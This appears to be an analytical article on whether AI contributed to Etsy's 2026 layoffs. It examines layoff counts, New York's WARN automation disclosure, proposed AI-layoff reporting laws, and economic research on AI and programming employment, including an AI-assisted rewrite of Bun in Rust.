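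The latest report covers November. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put total job cuts for the first 11 months at 41% below the same period of 2025. But *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that cuts attributed to AI rose from 54,694 a year earlier to 142,393. AI's share of all cuts rose even faster, from just under 5% to 21%, partly because huge federal job cuts had swollen the 2025 total.

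Most of the autumn's cuts attributed to AI came in November. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) puts AI's share of that month's cuts at 28%, or about 21,000 jobs, which leaves only about 5,000 for September and October combined. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, noted that consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI.

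Inland News Today also wrote that employers "shed" 75,321 jobs in November, as if the planned cuts had already happened. The firm records whatever figure an employer announces, even if the cuts will take years. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. This is less of a problem for Etsy's cut, because the company gave an approximate number and expected to be nearly finished within eight weeks.

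### New York's question about automation

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give advance notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Several states have stricter versions, including New York, where Etsy has its headquarters. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from employers that file these notices, and in March the department added a question about automation to its form.

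New York's WARN form has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). An employer that ticks it must name the technology.

Nearly a year after New York added the checkbox, Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 employees, and none gave AI as a reason. National Law Review reported the same result in May 2026. Giella repeated it on 3 December but wrote of "the year since" the change, which was 20 months old by then, so she may have been relying on the earlier count.

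If automation had contributed to layoffs at just one employer in 50, and all 162 employers had answered truthfully, the chance that none would answer yes would be about 4%. More likely, some employers read the question narrowly or chose not to answer it.

Employers had some excuse for not knowing how to answer, because New York changed its WARN form without changing the law behind it. According to an article in National Law Review, they might reasonably wonder whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether the question covers a minor cause or only the sole one. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

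Even so, an employer has to tick the box on the form if technology contributed to the layoffs, whether or not it drove them. An employer could therefore honestly give the answer Patel Goyal gave in her memo and still have to tick the box.

### Did Etsy have to answer it?

Etsy probably didn't have to answer, because the legal thresholds depend on how many people lose their jobs at one site.

| | Federal law | New York law |
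|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more employees | 50 or more full-time employees in the state |
| Smaller mass layoff | 50 to 499 people, if they are at least a third of the site | 25 to 249 people, if they are at least a third of the site |
| Larger mass layoff | 500 people, whatever their share | 250 people, whatever their share |
| Notice | 60 days | 90 days |

Even if all 220 people worked in Brooklyn, Etsy's cut was too small to meet either system's threshold for layoffs that count regardless of the share of staff affected. The cut would have had to meet the one-third test instead, and Etsy was laying off only 12% of its staff overall.

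A company that cuts 12% of its jobs can still cut a third of one office. If Etsy had an office of 75 people in New York and dismissed 25 of them, the state would require a notice. A larger site has to lose more people to meet the one-third test. Even if all 220 cuts were made at the Brooklyn headquarters, they would count as a mass layoff there only if 660 or fewer of Etsy's roughly 1,820 employees belonged to that site.

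The threshold is lower for closing a whole operating unit, at 50 people under federal law and 25 in New York, with no one-third test. Etsy described merging teams and removing layers of management, which sounds more like shrinking a department than closing one. Remote staff also complicate the count, because the law generally assigns them to the office they report to and Etsy hasn't published how many report to each office.

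The timetable also suggests that Etsy didn't expect to owe notice for most of the jobs. It planned to largely complete the cuts within 56 days of announcing them, which is shorter than either notice period. This is weak evidence, because an employer can pay people for the notice period instead of keeping them at work, and Etsy had allowed for legal delays.

New York publishes its WARN notices, so the state's list could show whether Etsy filed one. A notice would show how many jobs the company cut at a site, which Etsy hasn't disclosed. It probably wouldn't reveal anything about AI, because if Giella's account is up to date, any notice from Etsy left the box blank like all the others.

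If Etsy filed no notice, that wouldn't be evidence of concealment. It also wouldn't support the claim that AI did not drive the layoffs, because the state would never have asked Etsy about AI's role.

### What official statistics record

The government's monthly jobs report covers far more employers than Challenger does, but its headline figure is a net change. US employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). A net loss of 6,000 could result from 5,000,000 people leaving jobs and 4,994,000 starting them. The net figure can't be compared directly with the 75,321 cuts Challenger counted for the same month, because Challenger's count excludes hiring and includes cuts planned for later years.

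Another official survey, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, does count people leaving jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many people quit, how many they laid off or discharged, and how many left for other reasons such as retirement. The Bureau doesn't ask why employers laid people off, so a programmer laid off because an AI tool had taken over the work would be counted with a waiter laid off because the restaurant had closed.

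In recent years American employers have usually laid off or discharged between 1.5 million and 2 million people a month. Etsy's 220 would be roughly one in 8,000 of those, or a smaller share if some worked abroad. That is too few people to infer what happened at Etsy from a change in the national figures.

The bureau's Mass Layoff Statistics programme used to record employers' main economic reason for large layoffs, with automation and reorganisation among the choices. Federal budget cuts ended it in 2013, about a decade before AI became a common explanation for layoffs. The programme also relied on employers' answers, so it would probably have listed Etsy's layoffs as a reorganisation too.

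### Proposals to require disclosure

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to collect better information, but none of those below applied to Etsy in August 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September, amending California's WARN law to require employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The state will also publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology. The law takes effect in July 2027 and leaves the size thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). California's rule already covers more layoffs than New York's in one respect, because dismissing 50 people at a covered site counts in California even if they are a small share of the site's staff.

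Connecticut's AI law, which was signed in June and took effect in October, requires employers to say in their WARN notices whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change, Giella reported. Etsy had planned to finish its cuts on September 30, before the law took effect.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Supporters, who call it the AI Labor Information Act, were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). She hadn't acted by 4 September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026).

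An annual report would suit a case like Etsy's better than a WARN notice does. The reporting requirement would depend on the employer's size, not on how its layoffs were spread across offices, and the report could cover changes in hiring as well as dismissals. The company would still judge for itself whether AI had been a factor.

Another New York bill, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, would go much further by requiring employers to describe the tasks they were automating, name the supplier of the AI system and give affected staff a 90-day transition period. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. The bill would cover job losses caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation, so AI would not have to be the main cause. It was still a proposal when National Law Review described it in May.

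Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. It would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, and Congress had not passed either version by early December.

More disclosure rules could make the Challenger figures a worse measure of AI-related layoffs. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation approaches, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. An employer that blames AI in a press release would find it awkward to leave the AI box blank on a state form, and could most easily stay consistent by not mentioning AI in either.

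### Which way the counts err

The Challenger figure for AI can be too high or too low. AI washing inflates it, and so does attributing a whole layoff to AI when AI explains only part of it. The figure also combines layoffs due to replacement with those due to reallocation. Zhao, an expert interviewed in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, considers reallocation the real reason for many current layoffs. The figure therefore overstates the number of people replaced by machines.

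The figure is too low when AI contributed to layoffs but the employer gave another reason. Such layoffs would most likely be recorded as restructuring, which accounted for 73,649 cuts from January to August, compared with 116,175 for AI. If AI had caused a quarter of the restructuring cuts, its share of all cuts would have been 25% instead of 22%. If a third of the AI cuts had other causes, and nothing else changed, the share would have been about 15%. Nobody knows either fraction, so the published share is best read as a measure of how often employers give AI as their reason.

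New York's count of layoffs involving AI is almost certainly too low. It stands at zero, so it can't be too high, and Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance to admit AI's role as an obstacle before the question was on the form. The size thresholds also exclude many layoffs. Official statistics contain no figure for AI, so they can't overstate or understate its role, though people sometimes mistake a healthy national total for evidence that AI has had no effect.

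For Etsy, undercounting is the error that matters. Even if AI contributed to the August cuts, the Challenger report would probably list them as restructuring, and New York's records would probably show nothing. Both would look the same if Patel Goyal's denial was completely accurate, so they can't support it.

All these counts also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. If AI lets a company leave 50 engineering vacancies unfilled, the company announces no dismissals and files no WARN notice, and the official surveys record only that it hired fewer people.

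## What does research show about AI and software jobs?

Payroll records and household surveys show how many people work in an occupation, regardless of the reasons employers give for layoffs. They also reflect jobs that companies leave unfilled. Most of Etsy's cuts were in product and engineering, so research using these data helps readers judge how plausible it was that AI would reduce such jobs, before they consider evidence about Etsy itself.

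By late 2026 researchers had found fewer openings for young programmers and slower growth in programming jobs, but little sign of mass layoffs. They still disagree about how much of the slowdown AI caused.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study, uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. It covers between 3.5 million and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

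ChatGPT came out in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, every 100 of them would have become 110. They became 89 instead, a shortfall of 19%. The same measure gave 15% on data to July 2025. (Earlier versions of the study led with 13% and 16%, which came from a different calculation.)

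Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Etsy, by contrast, dismissed people it already employed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of Californian unemployment claims by Hyman and others, which found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

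The Stanford researchers describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap. When they adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Poor schooling during the pandemic might have hurt young graduates, which could look like an effect of AI. But AI may also hurt graduates because it reproduces what they learned from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

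The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP data and 2 points in a large government survey. But in professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey.

### Programmers of all ages

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks software developers separately each month. In July 2026, it showed that employment since ChatGPT's release had fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. Based on these averages, a department made up mostly of experienced engineers would not be expected to shrink.

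In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to track workers of every age in occupations where programming is an important skill. They found that employment in these occupations was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

Crane and Soto's method removes the effect of whole industries shrinking or growing. For example, if an industry with 1,000 workers, 200 of them programmers, shrinks to 900, it would have 180 programmers left if they kept their share. If only 160 remain, something specific to programmers eliminated the other 20 jobs. Crane and Soto made this comparison across all industries and concluded that a shock specific to programmers occurred at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The method can't identify what the shock was, so AI is only one possible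 cause.

The same household survey can also miss such effects. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Chandar, one of the Stanford researchers, that used the survey to compare more and less AI-exposed occupations in general and found no systematic difference in employment.

### Companies that adopted AI

A study that ranks occupations by exposure to AI doesn't show whether a particular employer uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers about this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the successor to their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied, and the researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

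They then compared how pay and hours changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't. If both groups' pay rose by 5%, for example, the estimated effect of chatbots on pay would be zero. The estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 2%. There was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost people at similar rates to the others.

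Denmark had the same decline in young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but the firms that adopted AI weren't responsible for it. That is evidence against the idea that AI replaced these workers, but weaker evidence against the idea that employers hired less because they expected AI to do the work, since they could do that before adopting it. The data also end 20 months before Etsy's layoffs, and coding tools improved a great deal in that time.

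More recent American data point towards job growth. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked payments to AI suppliers with employment records for 21,559 US firms, up to February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Over the two years after adoption, the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee had about 10% more staff than similar firms that adopted later. Their entry-level staff grew by 12%, and their engineering teams also grew. Adopters that spent less showed no detectable change.

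I would not read this as AI creating jobs, and neither should anyone deciding about Etsy.

Firms that adopted AI were already larger and growing faster, and a growing company can afford both more software and more staff. Comparing them with firms that adopted it later reduces this problem but does not remove it. Two of the researchers work for Ramp, whose spending software supplied the payment data, and the third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the employment records.

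A 2025 paper by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, was less encouraging. It found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly through slower hiring. The results may differ partly because Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified adopters by looking for AI skills in job advertisements, while Kharazian and colleagues looked for payments.

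### Other reasons for weak software hiring

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Software usually costs money now and earns it back later, so higher rates make fewer projects worthwhile. A project that costs $1 million and returns $1.1 million after two years beats a bank account paying 1% a year, but not one paying 6%. The Stanford estimate barely changed after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but the sensitivity measure mostly reflects industries that make goods and may not capture how rates affect software. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against rates as the explanation.

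Technology companies also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and a company with too many engineers will recruit fewer for a while. ADP's data show a similar boom and reversal across jobs exposed to AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 points above its pre-pandemic level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30 points. The end of the boom can account for the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

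From 2022, a tax change required US companies to spread the deduction for research costs, including programmers' pay, over several years. A company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on programmers in the United States could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on the other $900,000 even though it had already spent that money. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, so this rule is a poor explanation for cuts in August 2026.

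Employers can also move work abroad, which appears in US payroll data only as the loss of an American job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that people can't do remotely, which are hard to move abroad. Programming is easy to do remotely, so this finding is weak evidence about programming jobs.

Their other main check, which leaves out technology firms and computer occupations, has the same weakness. The gap remains, so overhiring and the tax rule can't explain the whole pattern, but they could still explain much of the decline in software. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers wrote that the fall in young developers' employment had various causes. They also found that, after allowing for changes at each firm, the wider decline in exposed jobs became significant only in 2024.

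Some of the decline came too early for AI to be the main cause. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than in January 2018. In 2023, the leading AI systems solved only 4.4% of the problems on a standard software engineering test.

Overhiring is a weaker explanation for Etsy's 2026 layoffs than for the industry's slump, because Etsy had already cut 11% of its staff in December 2023 and had added few people since.

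### What AI coding tools could do by mid-2026

By 2026, AI coding tools were far more capable. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. He converted its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May, as the only engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude.

He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The first full version produced about 16,000 errors when the copies tried to build it. They fixed these, then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed.

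Sumner put the rewrite's cost at about $165,000 at list prices. The rewrite introduced 19 faults that he knew of, all since fixed. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, so the rewrite took roughly 1% of the human time.

Few programming jobs suit AI as well as this one, because the old program defined what the new one had to do and more than a million automatic checks showed whether it did. An engineer deciding how Etsy should help someone find a wedding present has no comparable way to check the answer. Sumner also works for Anthropic and used a model the company hadn't yet released.

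His account appeared on 8 July, less than four weeks before Etsy's audit committee approved the layoffs, so it is better evidence of what an executive could expect from AI in the coming year than of what Etsy's own tools had already done.

### Why faster work need not mean fewer jobs

Sumner wrote that his team would never have done the Bun rewrite by hand, because it would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes. AI made the project worthwhile without eliminating three engineering jobs.

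Whether this happens often enough to protect jobs, as Colburn expected, depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. If AI halves the time each project takes, a company with 100 engineers would need 80 to complete 60% more projects and 120 to complete 140% more.

TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that better tools have led to more developers in the past because demand for software grew enough. Crane and Soto think AI is more likely to have this effect in the long run, since businesses need time to think of new products. AI could therefore reduce programming jobs at first and increase them later.

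Programming is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up 40% of the week and AI makes it four times faster, the engineer saves 30% of the week. Meetings, planning and testing take as long as before.

### From an average to one company

Even a perfect measurement of AI's average effect wouldn't show whether AI caused a particular layoff. The table uses invented numbers for ten imaginary online retailers with 100 engineers each. Three of the retailers announce layoffs.

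| | Retailers in case A | Retailers in case B |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Leads two companies to lay off 20 engineers each, and three others to hire 10 more each | Leads each of the ten companies to leave one vacancy unfilled |
| AI's net effect on 1,000 jobs | 10 fewer (1%) | 10 fewer (1%) |
| Companies with layoffs for other reasons | One | Three |
| Layoff announcements that AI caused | Two of three | None of three |

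A researcher would find the same 1% decline in both cases, even though AI caused two of the three layoffs in case A and none in case B.

Payroll evidence suggests that employers have adjusted to AI mainly by hiring less, which makes AI a less likely cause of a layoff than the decline in young programmers' jobs might imply. The slowdown in employment among programmers of all ages and the rapid progress of AI tools make AI a more likely cause. None of these studies estimates the probability that AI caused layoffs at a company like Etsy.

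Averages matter most when evidence about the company itself is thin. For example, one reader might put the chance that AI contributed to a layoff at 20% and another at 40%. If both then learn of an executive's remark that is three times as likely if AI contributed as if it didn't, their estimates should rise to 43% and 67%, so they would still disagree about whether AI probably contributed. If they instead found an internal plan that was 20 times as likely if AI contributed, their estimates would rise to 83% and 93%, and their different starting points would hardly matter.
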